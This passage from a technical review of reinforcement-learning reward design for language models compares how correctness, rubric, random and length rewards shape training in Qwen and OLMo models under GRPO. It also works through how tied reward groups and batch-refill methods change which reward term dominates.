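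| Model | As released | After reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned first | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |

Whether the reward worked depended on how often the model produced the quotation by chance. The largest model learned nothing, and the smallest nearly always succeeded after fine-tuning. The chance that at least one rollout in a group of eight contains the quotation is about 25% for Qwen2-7B and 2.5% for Qwen2-1.5B, both as released. In groups without it, the correctness term cannot distinguish between rollouts. Comparing only these two models would wrongly suggest that the reward works on large models and fails on small ones.

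Task difficulty can produce the same effect even when model size is fixed. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME problem that it solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the final answer raised this rate to 10.2%. When a judge model also gave credit for five intermediate results, the rate rose to 92.2%. An intermediate reward that adds a point or two on problems the model often solves may therefore account for most of the improvement on problems it rarely solves. This is an idealized case, because the team wrote the reward for one problem and tested the model on the same problem.

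### Narrow and broad sets of prompts

Clay and colleagues also tested whether the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either a narrow set of 100 mathematics problems or a broad set of 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Training on the narrow set raised accuracy on mathematics tests, as in *Spurious Rewards*. Training on the broad set barely changed accuracy on the MATH benchmark and lowered it on AMC.

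An instruction-trained OLMo 3 model got worse when trained on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 mixed prompts. With the mathematics problems, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32% by step 400, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only 2 or 3 points. With the mixed prompts, its scores on all three tests collapsed at around step 400, just as its output became much less predictable.

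Clay and colleagues attribute both results to the responses the model samples. On a narrow set of tasks, random rewards reinforce the responses the model already favors, which helps if those are usually right. On a broad set, random rewards go to almost any response to any prompt, which erodes what the model has learned. This doesn't fully explain OLMo 3, which initially favored right answers on GSM8K but still got worse. The researchers suggest that its mathematical habits were weaker than Qwen's, but they didn't measure this separately.

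The narrow set contains only mathematics, but it also has a hundredth as many prompts and repeats each far more often. Shao, Li and colleagues got their gains from the collection that supplied the 100 Qwen problems, apparently using all of it, so the subject probably matters more than the number of prompts. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems and on 100 mixed prompts would separate the two effects. Completely random rewards are also an extreme case. A developer might combine an accurate check for mathematics with a noisy judge for conversation, and these runs don't test whether the noise would damage the mathematics too.

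### Which prompts carry a signal?

When different tasks use different rewards, the share of prompts in the training set can be a poor guide to which reward dominates. Suppose 70% of prompts are mathematics problems with a correctness term and 30% are open-ended questions with a rubric term. Suppose also that in 60% of the mathematics groups, the rollouts are all correct or all wrong. Rewards don't vary within those groups, so only 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of all prompts carry a correctness signal. Up to 30% carry a rubric signal, because graded scores rarely tie. Rubric prompts can therefore make up a slight majority (up to 52%) of the informative prompts, even though most of the training set is mathematics.

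The balance also shifts as the model improves. If the share of tied mathematics groups rises to 80%, the prompts on which correctness provides a training signal fall to 14% of all prompts and less than a third of the informative ones.

Counting prompts is a reasonable first estimate because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives every informative group advantages of similar size. Without that division, the spread of rewards within each group also matters. If the typical spread is 0.5 for correctness and 0.1 for the rubric, their shares are in the ratio 28 × 0.5 = 14 to 30 × 0.1 = 3, so correctness supplies 82% of the push.

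Some training methods discard tied groups, and Gupta and Joshi give DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as an example. The effect on the balance depends on how the developer refills the batch.

| Treatment of tied groups | Correctness share of informative prompts | Prompts sampled for each one used |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 48% | 1.00 |
| Discard and refill from the whole mixture | 48% | 1.72 |
| Discard and refill with the same kind of task | 70% | 2.05 |

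Refilling the batch from the whole mixture leaves the balance unchanged, though every prompt in the batch then contributes to the update. Replacing mathematics prompts only with other mathematics prompts restores the intended 70% share, but the model has to write responses to about twice as many prompts. The mathematics problems that remain are also of middling difficulty for that model, so the training set changes in content as well as proportion.

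A filter on total reward can fail when another reward term is added, as in the length-limit runs of Liu and colleagues. If the mathematics prompts also have a length term that varies within every group, the filter keeps groups that tie on correctness. The model can then learn only about length from 42% of all prompts, a larger share than for either correctness or the rubric. Filtering on correctness alone would remove these groups.

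Jia and colleagues varied the share of problems with rubrics, which is close to changing the task mix, but every problem kept its correctness check, so the rubric never replaced correctness. A developer who mixes separate tasks can find each reward term's actual share from the reward logs by counting, for each task, the groups in which that term varies.
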